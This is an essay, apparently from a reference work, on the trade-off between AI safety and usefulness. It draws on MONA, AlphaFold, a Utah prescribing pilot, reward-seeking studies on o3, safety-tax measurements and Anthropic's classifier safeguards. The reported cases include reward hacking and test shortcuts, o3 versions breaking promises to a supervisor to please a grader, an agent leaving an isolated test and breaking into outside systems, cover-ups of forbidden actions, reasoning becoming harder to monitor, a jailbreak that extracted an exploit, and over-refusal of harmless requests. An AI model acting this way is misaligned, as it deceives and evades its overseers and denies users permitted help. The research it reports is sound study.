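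Farquhar and colleagues also accept a concern, which they trace largely to Ngo's essay, that an agent with its own goals might use a single step to commit its later selves to those goals, even though training never rewarded this. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes how an agent that cares only about its own reward might still cooperate with other versions of itself. The agent has two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point. The second takes 1 point from the agent and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that cares only about its own episode seems to have every reason to press the first button. But if it expects the next agent to reason as it does, it may press the second, hoping to receive 10 points after losing 1.

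### Replication and use since 2025

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath (2026) returned to the camera experiment, this time with an overseer that had to learn its judgements. He first confirmed the original contrast using data Google DeepMind had released for neural-network agents. The ordinary agent hacked its reward 91.5 per cent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 per cent of the time. With perfect approval, the MONA agent never hacked its reward and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time.

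Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and one the probability of hacking, and used the difference as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

This looks like the dilemma, since the agent was safe mainly because it seldom achieved anything. But Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and notes that more training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back. The result does show that MONA's near-perfect score depended on an overseer that already had the value of every move.

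MONA does not appear to have entered frontier training. The closest widely used method, training chatbots on people's ratings of single answers, is also myopic. When a commenter asked in early 2025 why companies weren't already using MONA, Shah replied that current systems did little serious reward hacking, so developers probably wouldn't want it yet. By then, the core team had moved on to other work.

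That reason for waiting has since weakened. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe agents that call a search tool for show and then guess the answer, and agents that write shortcuts into their code to pass tests. They attribute such behaviour partly to training that rewards only the final outcome of a long task, and list MONA among the remedies. But MONA would not prevent hacks that take only one step, and developers can still fix many of the others as they find them.

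Developers who wait until they can no longer detect the hacks may find it hard to switch. One of MONA's authors has argued that a first attempt at that point would go badly, because labs would have had no practice giving useful approval.

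## AlphaFold and other narrow superhuman systems

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has a simpler limit than any of the five designs, because it models only molecules. It predicts these shapes far better than any person could, and hardly anyone worries that it will pursue goals of its own. If it is both safe and useful, it is a counterexample to the claim that a safe AI must be useless.

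### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps explain what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers had determined about 100,000 unique structures but knew billions of amino acid sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* notes that only 35 per cent of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, and that many of those entries covered just a fragment of the protein.

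AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins and, where they exist, a few known structures of its relatives. The related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together, even when they are far apart in the chain (*Starting at Go* calls this one of the field's foundational ideas). The program predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

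Jumper and colleagues trained the network on structures from the archive, mainly by scoring how far its predicted atoms lay from the measured ones. They then used it to predict the structures of about 356,000 more sequences and trained a new network on a mix of these predictions and measured structures. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

In 2020, AlphaFold entered CASP, a blind test of predictions against protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet released. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46. The predictions get much worse when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, or when its shape depends mostly on other proteins it attaches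 to.

Two of AlphaFold's creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that researchers have used AlphaFold's predictions in work towards a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. By September 2026, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered more than 260 million predictions for free.

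AlphaFold is useful without the abilities that make an agent dangerous. It makes no plans and has no model of its users, and its training score depended on the positions of atoms, not on what scientists later did with the predictions. For a protein of 384 amino acids, it outputs the coordinates of roughly 3,000 atoms, or 9,000 numbers. The designers of a low-bandwidth oracle would never allow an answer that long, but AlphaFold can't compose a message to manipulate its users because it has no model of them. DeepMind also incurred no alignment tax, since it had no stronger general system to weaken.

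### Four replies

In his claim about scissors, Yudkowsky asked for something very useful that people could do by cutting clay, and AlphaFold's 260 million predicted protein structures are a fair answer. The objection therefore survives only if "useful" means decisive, which makes it a narrower claim than the one about scissors. AlphaFold does not refute that narrower claim, because it has not performed a pivotal act and no catalogue of proteins would stop a reckless lab from building a dangerous AI.

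Critics can also point out that AlphaFold's output is of little use without human scientists. Randolph describes the predictions as a starting point for experiments that might otherwise have taken months or years. If finding a structure takes one year of a five-year project, AlphaFold can shorten the project to four years at best. The faster the narrow tools become, the more a lab gains by automating the work people do between them, which is Branwen's argument about tools and agents.

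DeepMind has moved from narrow scientific systems toward general ones. In July 2026, news broke that it had dissolved the AlphaFold team, and *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) linked the decision to the company's focus on its general model, Gemini. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said that for nine years the company's strategy had been to give each project one clear scientific goal, but that the strategy had changed (凤凰网科技, *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队*, 2026). The company now concentrates on Gemini-based systems that help scientists and may eventually automate parts of their research.

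This is some evidence of competitive insufficiency, but Gemini did not replace AlphaFold at predicting protein structures. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that the breakup was unsurprising because DeepMind had done what it set out to do. Other groups still build narrow protein tools. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas made with one of them, ESMFold2.

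A more serious difficulty is that protein folding suited machine learning unusually well. Moult thinks DeepMind chose it because success would be easy to demonstrate, both to itself and to the world. The proxy objective, the distance between predicted and measured atom positions, closely matches what scientists care about, so it left little room for reward hacking. The archive also held results from decades of careful experiments.

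Many important problems lack both advantages. Moult lists several unsolved problems even within biology, such as how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. Nobody has an archive of 100,000 AI policy decisions with the right answers attached. AlphaFold therefore shows that the dilemma fails for some valuable tasks, but it is weak evidence about tasks whose success is hard to measure.

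The last reply is that narrow systems can be misused. In September 2026, the AlphaFold database opened a section on viruses with pandemic potential to help people develop vaccines and antiviral drugs. Knowing the shape of a viral protein is far from enough to make a virus, but more capable biological tools could help attackers as well as defenders. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that an expert virology AI should probably face stricter rules than its general ability would suggest, even if it is narrow and passive. He also warns that users can probably remove the safeguards from any powerful system that its makers release for modification.

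A narrow system isn't automatically safe, but the danger comes from the people who use it. Governments can respond by controlling access to the few tools that need it, without making every narrow tool weaker.

### Could one superhuman skill be decisive?

AlphaFold's task was never going to be decisive. It is harder to say whether a system could be superhuman at one decisive engineering task and ordinary at everything else. The usual example is nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules. A system that was brilliant at designing such machines but no better than most people at hacking or persuasion might be able to perform a pivotal act without being able to escape its makers' control.

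Some of Yudkowsky's critics argue that evolution prepared people to resist liars but not to do physics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything should surpass people at mathematics and engineering long before it could deceive them. His defenders answer that people fall for crude scams every day. They also expect any system able to design working nanotechnology to understand computer hardware well enough to break out of it, and to have a good model of its operators. The critics reply that the defenders are assuming the system learns all these skills together.

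AlphaFold supports critics of the dilemma up to a point. It learned to generalize narrowly, from known proteins to unfamiliar ones, without gaining any skill at persuasion. But it had an archive of known proteins to learn from, and no such archive exists for working molecular machines. A system for designing those machines would have to make up for the missing examples with its own experiments or broader reasoning, and either would make it less like AlphaFold.

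A task can also sound narrower than it is. Aguirre's example is driving. A fairly small AI system can drive reasonably well, but a system needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough for public roads, where unusual things happen.

How far a skill can be separated from dangerous ones probably depends on its subject. A system can learn a lot about molecules without learning about people. Separation looks much less plausible if the decisive task is to design a safe AI, because the system would have to understand how agents deceive their overseers and how attackers break into software. Experts might still be able to check the proofs in an AI safety textbook written by the system, but much of the work is deciding what to prove.

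Some people who believe a narrow superhuman engineer is possible still don't think developers could get one just by training a powerful system and confining it. They expect developers would have to monitor its internal workings and steer what it learned.

### Aguirre's case for narrow tools

Aguirre argues that society doesn't need a decisive system, because ordinary tools can supply almost everything people want from AI. He thinks the most dangerous systems are those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. AlphaGo was superhuman at one game, and a self-driving car is autonomous within one task. A system with any two of the properties needs careful management, but Aguirre doesn't want developers to build one with all three.

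Aguirre mainly proposes liability and limits on computing power. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. They could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable. Governments would also cap the computing that goes into any AI model, initially at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. AlphaFold would fall far below this cap, since by his figures it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing behind GPT-4.

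Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by waiting to build more powerful systems. Medical researchers with better tools would still make discoveries, although he accepts that cures would take longer and considers this a real loss. He argues that waiting is worth it because people can still build more powerful systems later, once they know how to do so safely, but may not be able to undo a catastrophe.

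This answer to the competitive objection relies on law, so it works only as well as the law is enforced. Aguirre also admits that the three properties are hard to separate, because pushing one very far tends to increase the others. An extremely capable general system, for example, may be easy to make autonomous. His scheme is therefore more convincing for systems like AlphaFold than for very capable general systems that are merely intended to stay passive.

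The mathematical results of 2026 count against the claim that people would lose little if AI were kept narrow. The main ones, including the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, came from general models, even though mathematics should favour narrow systems because a proof checker tests success as cleanly as CASP does. Claude, which formalised Fermat's Last Theorem mostly on its own, combined autonomy, generality and great skill. Under Aguirre's rules, Anthropic would have had to show that the system was controllable or accept strict liability for it.

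These results don't prove that a narrow system would have failed. A lab that already has a strong general model can apply it to mathematics without building anything new, so general models could dominate for commercial reasons alone. But general knowledge probably helped too. Much of what mathematicians know is in the papers and textbooks that language models are trained on, whereas the archive used to train AlphaFold consists of measurements. If this is right, narrow systems will compete best with general models in fields where the important data are not in words.

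The results are also relevant to the argument about deception. A general model can evidently surpass mathematicians at some problems while people still supervise its work, as the critics predicted. But general models also pick up other skills, as shown by the agent that escaped from OpenAI's training environment in September.

### Acne treatments from a short list

How people judge a bounded design depends on what they want from it, as a much more modest system shows. In a one-year pilot in Utah, announced in October 2026, an AI made by Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. It uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data to select from a list of pre-approved treatments. The list contains only topical treatments, such as creams, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

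ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which doctors' supervision loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a sample once a week.

Like a low-bandwidth oracle, the system can choose only among answers that people have already judged acceptable. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations. A mistake would usually mean prescribing the wrong cream, but the list of approved answers gives less protection if the system fails to notice that a patient doesn't have acne.

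Utah Medical Board (2026) raised a related worry about an earlier pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. The board argued that even a refill requires fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug, and it recommended suspending that pilot. Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill and described such agreements as controlled tests. Nolla worked with the board before its own launch.

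Armstrong and Levinstein feared that loosening a limit in stages might take an agent straight from useless to catastrophic. In Utah, an error at any stage should usually be small enough to correct, so officials can learn from it and tighten the review again. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm or using its exemption for any service outside the agreed proposal.

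Whether the system is useful enough depends on whose needs it has to meet. It may be useful from the first stage to a patient with mild acne and no dermatologist nearby, at a price starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The company also wants to free dermatologists for harder cases, but the first stage does little to achieve this because a doctor still has to approve every prescription. A patient with severe acne gets nothing from the system at any stage. Christiano's test of near-parity would ordinarily count against it too, since an AI that could prescribe any drug would help more people, but the state has not allowed such an AI to compete with it.

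## What current language models show

Current language models are a harder test of the safety-capability dilemma than AlphaFold or an AI that prescribes acne treatment, because they are general, many work as agents, and more than a billion people use AI under safeguards that its makers admit are imperfect. If no AI can be both safe and useful, these models should by now be either dangerous or not very useful.

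Current language models can complete large technical projects. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the payments company Stripe used it to migrate a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, spent over a week on genomics research with little human input. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*, despite being a hundred times smaller. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the November versions solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, compared with 11 days for the proof in September.

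### What people predicted before 2024

In 2012, Karnofsky expected an AI that only gave advice to be extraordinarily useful and honest, while Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get it to figure out what its user wanted. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein used a cancer example to warn about very powerful systems that take a goal too literally. In 2022, Yudkowsky used a comparison with red and blue cars to imply that a system strong enough for one decisive task would be strong at many others.

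Also in 2022, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the easiest path to transformative AI would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) traces the idea of a reward-seeker to Cotra and to Joe Carlsmith's 2023 work. A reward-seeker is a model that comes to care about whatever produces its reward instead of the task its developers intended.

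Yudkowsky's doubt about working out what users want has held up worst. People now describe tasks to language models in ordinary words, and the models usually understand them. When a model does go wrong, misunderstanding is often not the reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked an unreleased version of an OpenAI model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data suggesting that an automated grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

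Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind a much more powerful AI than any that exists, so today's models don't refute their warning. Judging by these models, though, a system seems able to learn what people mean long before it becomes that powerful. A system that understands what people mean is less likely to cause a disaster by taking instructions too literally, but it won't necessarily do what they mean.

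Yudkowsky's prediction about general skills was much more accurate. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which matters for gene therapy. The model outperformed specialised protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. Karnofsky was right about usefulness, although labs soon turned from chatbots to agents. He was less accurate about honesty, since the request for an odd number shows that even a model that only answers questions can learn a reason to give the wrong answer.

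None of these predictions includes an estimate of how useful a system has to be before it becomes dangerous. Cotra's is the easiest to test because it has a stated cause, training without specific countermeasures, and researchers have now examined models trained in roughly that way.

### Models that learn to please their grader

When a language model trains on tasks such as coding problems, its reward often comes from an automated grader. The model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's output which it is doing.

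Højmark and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained it on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated some false claim as fact. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer for-loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse, and both copies then did the same coding tasks. If f stands for using list comprehensions, the grader gap is

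(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers for-loops).

The gap is positive if the model serves the grader and negative if it serves the user. Comparing two copies of the model removes the effect of simply reading a lot about list comprehensions. If the prompt had stated the grader's preference, a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

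They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, the gap changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

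*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

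| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early one. This responsiveness helps developers as long as the grader rewards what they want. It becomes dangerous when the grader is wrong or absent, or can no longer affect anything the model cares about.

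The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward. The cheating version had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who worked on the study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. Meinke imagines a model that could pass a set of software tests by writing the expected answers into its code, but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it. The model has behaved as intended, so its developers have nothing to correct, but it might cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

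The o3 results support the dilemma's assumption that usefulness and risk rise together, because a training run meant to make the model more capable also made it more of a reward-seeker. They don't show that the released o3 had the same tendency, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. vigji tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Both results could be right if the tendency develops only after more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received.

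Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits of a model become more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a lab can run 100,000 training attempts. If it divides them evenly among 10 environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts to practice a trick that works in only one of them. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 100. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so the model can practice that in all 100,000 attempts either way.

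An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that making reward-seeking rarer at the start may not be enough, because it can still dominate by the end if there is enough variety. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity. If that power were a half, making reward-seeking a hundred times rarer would raise the variety needed only tenfold.

But sincerely trying to do what the developers want is also useful in every environment, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader is wrong. If graders reward the wrong behaviour in 2 per cent of environments, a reward-seeker gains an advantage in those environments. That advantage could add up over a long training run, but developers could reduce it by improving their graders, without making the model less general.

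If labs can't improve the graders enough, the dilemma becomes much more plausible for language models. Labs vary their training so that models can do many kinds of work, and that variety would then make the models less trustworthy.

### Whether control has kept up

Reinforcement learning can also make models safer. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the models did better on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, using 100 rounds of training with 512 attempts in each. The model improved in subjects outside its training and became harder to corrupt with prompts that asked it to play a hostile character. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough for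 them or because newer models had less room to improve.

Usefulness has also risen without a matching rise in measured misbehaviour. Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for actions such as deception and helping users do harm, found similarly low levels in Mythos 5 and the much weaker Opus 4.8. However, a reward-seeker would also try to do well on such an assessment. Højmark and colleagues saw OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treat a conflict between grader and user as a test and submit the code the user preferred.

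Everyday use is better evidence in one respect, because most of it is not graded. If models behaved well only to please a grader, they should often behave badly in ordinary use, yet people rely on them for a growing range of work. The evidence is still incomplete, because ordinary requests resemble training tasks. Habits learned from a grader might carry over to these requests but could fail in less familiar situations.

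People have also kept the ability to withdraw a model. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and the government lifted the controls 19 days later (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). This is what human control should look like, but a hostile model too weak to resist would have gone offline in the same way.

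Current models have failed in serious ways. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated security test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

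Such behaviour may also become harder to detect. Developers often catch it by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

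Lindsey's team is therefore working on tools that read a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on some of these tools in its products, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. Models could thus stay as safe as they are now while their developers lose much of the evidence of that safety.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

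Fable and Mythos are an unusually clear test of a bounded design because they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. The limit depends on the subject of a request and who makes it. The model can still plan and act for days on other work.

Separate AI systems called classifiers enforce the limit. In Fable 5, they checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier detected one, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

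This is a small handicap on average. If a fraction w of sessions fall back and the weaker model is worth a fraction g of the stronger one in those sessions, the limited system keeps

1 − w(1 − g)

of the unlimited one's usefulness. With w at 0.05 and g at a half, that is 97.5 per cent, which would easily meet Christiano's test of near-parity.

The average gives every session equal weight, though. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and at launch Fable 5 sent most biology questions to Opus. If the affected sessions were worth ten times as much as the others, Fable would keep only about 83 per cent of the value. For a biologist without access to Mythos, the loss could be far greater.

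Requests about biology are also hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives the example of a live vaccine, which scientists can't develop without growing the pathogen they want to stop. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might ask the same question, so a classifier based only on the question can't allow one and block the other. Approving users individually avoids this problem if Anthropic can tell researchers from attackers and approved users keep their access secure.

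The first months showed the trade-off in practice. Before release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. Their report prompted the export controls. Anthropic said the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it added a classifier that blocks the method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

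In August, Anthropic instead made its biology safeguards less restrictive. It spent several weeks rewriting the rules for which requests the classifiers should allow, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms and lab results now get through far more often, while the riskier kinds of research remain blocked. If the new rules catch as many dangerous requests as the old ones did, Anthropic made the system more useful without making it less safe, as the owner of the cleaning robot did by improving its proxy. The fall in fallbacks doesn't show whether they do, because it measures only how often the safeguards act.

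Yudkowsky's example of the cars still applies. Anthropic built a model that has dangerous skills and added systems to stop most people from using them, which is why a jailbreak can make them available again. These systems also protect mainly against misuse. Anthropic says Fable and Mythos should have the same tendencies, and a model with a tendency to mislead its users could do so while writing ordinary business software. Designers also have to list the dangerous subjects in advance, which low-impact agents were meant to make unnecessary.

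### Has the dangerous level moved?

Defenders of the objection can say that none of this tests it, because AI has not yet reached the dangerous level. Yudkowsky's argument concerned systems able to perform a pivotal act, and no current model can do that. People can still withdraw current models and repair most of the harm they cause. On this reading, today's models are safe because their abilities are limited, and the growth of reward-seeking is an early sign of what will happen when those limits disappear. Demski and Garrabrant warned in 2019 that there might be few signs of optimisation's worst effects while it was still weak.

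Critics can answer that defenders can save the objection only by redefining "useful". Yudkowsky's foam-wrapped scissors couldn't cut paper, whereas today's models complete months of engineering in a day and produce new science. If every achievement stops counting as important once an AI manages it safely, then "useful" means "useful enough to be dangerous", and the objection is true by definition. Anthropic has said that Mythos-class models reached a threshold of significant risk, and it released the first one only to selected organisations in April. But two months later it had a limited version that it considered safe for general use.

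The critics are right about the general claim, at least where the risk is misuse and people can recover from mistakes. But Yudkowsky can fairly deny changing the required level of capability himself, since his GPU example already set it very high in 2022. Current models have not reached that level, and they do not show that a system able to reach it would be uncontrollable.

Researchers could test the two readings by measuring reward-seeking in finished models, after safety training, over several generations. They could make one copy of each model believe that a grader rewards the intended behaviour, a second that a grader rewards the opposite, and a third that nobody will grade it. If AI just hasn't reached the dangerous level yet, the differences between the copies should grow as models become more capable, or developers should have to give up more and more usefulness to keep them small.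 If the objection is wrong, the copies should keep behaving alike with little loss of usefulness, including on long tasks with real opportunities to cheat.

Evidence from language models can settle the dispute only if both sides say beforehand what level of ability counts as dangerous. A defender of the objection might choose an AI that can run a leading lab's research for a year without human help. If several such systems did that work and still accepted correction when they believed nobody was grading them, the defender would have to give up the objection or explain why that level was wrong. If the differences between the copies had grown steadily as systems approached that level, critics of the objection could no longer cite the good behaviour of weaker models as a reason to continue.

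## A sharp limit or a gradual cost

The safety-capability dilemma is strongest if no system past some level of capability can be both safe and useful. If each gain in safety only makes a system somewhat less useful, designers can work on reducing that loss, and the objection holds only while the loss is too large.

The forum post *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* states the gradual version of the dilemma, that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, another agent achieves more of it unsafely. This is plausible but doesn't establish much, since the unsafe agent might achieve only slightly more. A commenter thinks the harder problem is a threshold, probably not far above the ability of an average person, below which every agent is essentially safe and above which more and more agents are unsafe. Some agents above the threshold could still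 be safe, but designers would have to find them.

### What safety training costs

Researchers usually measure an alignment tax by testing a model before and after safety training. If Φ is the model's score on tests of general ability, the tax is

Φ(before) − Φ(after).

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, measured how safety training affected Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained the model first on examples of safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its score for resisting harmful requests rose from 45 to 96 out of 100, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 64 to 52. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by slightly more than a point.

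Training changes a model in many small steps, and a step towards safer answers can damage another skill by accident. Sun and colleagues estimate which directions of change matter for general ability and remove them from each safety step. If g is the safety step and u is one such direction, with length 1, the corrected step is

g − (g · u)u.

For example, if g is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the corrected step is (0, 4). It keeps four fifths of the original length and, to a first approximation, does not change the general skill. With this correction, Qwen's score for following instructions stayed at 64 and its resistance to harmful requests reached 97, but its MMLU score fell by almost three points. The correction worked less well on Llama 3.1-8B, whose instruction score fell from 67 to 58, compared with 43 without the correction. Its resistance to harmful requests was 94, compared with nearly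 100 without the correction. In one comparison, the correction also increased training time from less than two hours to almost three.

The tax can be much larger for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of refusals, one with a short, fixed line of thought and one with long reasoning. The table gives the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers.

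| Version of the model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model both more capable and more harmful, as the dilemma predicts. Training on the short refusals then nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than before it learned to reason. The trade-off seemed unavoidable to Huang and colleagues, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes.

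Later results suggest that "inevitably" is too strong. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several remedies, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, mix safety training with mathematics and coding problems, and correct a safety step only when it would make the model's reasoning worse. Their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 73.8 across five ability tests, up from 73.4 before the training. A 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, while its average safety score rose from 44 to 93.

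But the smaller model also refused 48 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 5 per cent. Extra training on such requests reduced this to 22 per cent. Most of the performance loss had shifted from reasoning to everyday helpfulness, which tests of mathematics and coding don't measure.

The loss in helpfulness also depends on the user's language. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with copies that lacked the mechanism behind refusals. They asked harmless questions on sensitive subjects in six languages, and another AI judged which answer was more helpful. They measured the loss as the share of comparisons won by the copy without the mechanism. Users of other languages usually lost more than English speakers, and many also got weaker protection from harmful answers. Refusals explained only part of the loss. On two of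 the three sets of questions, the original model usually answered, but often with less practical detail.

One of the four models, Qwen3-32B, seemed to reverse the pattern, with a tax of 57 per cent in English and 45 per cent in Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety mechanisms that often failed to engage outside English. A low tax can therefore mean that the safety training didn't work. Where a model is both less safe and less useful in a language than it is in English, developers can probably improve both at once.

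In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the text used before any safety training. About 1 per cent of one model's text consisted of invented documents about AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas, such as whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. On a second set of dilemmas, for which they had generated no documents, the share fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

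After further training, the model that had read the documents averaged 45 per cent on seven tests of ability, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had not. When the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the average was 47 per cent. These are small losses for a large change in the model's answers, but the dilemmas offered only two choices each, and a model that picks the right answer in a test might not act on it.

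That test is also the only one of these that measures what a system would choose for itself, while the others mainly measure how it handles harmful requests. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and warn that safety scores can improve while actual safety remains uncertain. The measured taxes are good evidence that safety scores can improve with little loss of capability, but much weaker evidence about systems that understand the tests and have reasons to pass them.

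### How the cost depends on the design

As of 2025, researchers had tried few bounded designs on leading models, so Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on judgement. It rejects quantilizers and similar designs as too damaging to capability because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, most of which may be harmless. Myopic training restricts only plans that extend beyond the training horizon, and an overseer's approval, as in MONA, can restore some of the lost capability.

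The difference is like the one between an engine that can't exceed 30 kilometres an hour and a speed limit outside schools. A limit aimed at the dangerous cases sacrifices less capability, if designers know which cases those are. Google DeepMind gives no figures for either design, and it developed MONA itself, so its judgement is not independent evidence. But its reasoning is persuasive, and it implies that the capability lost under one bounded design is a poor guide to the loss under another.

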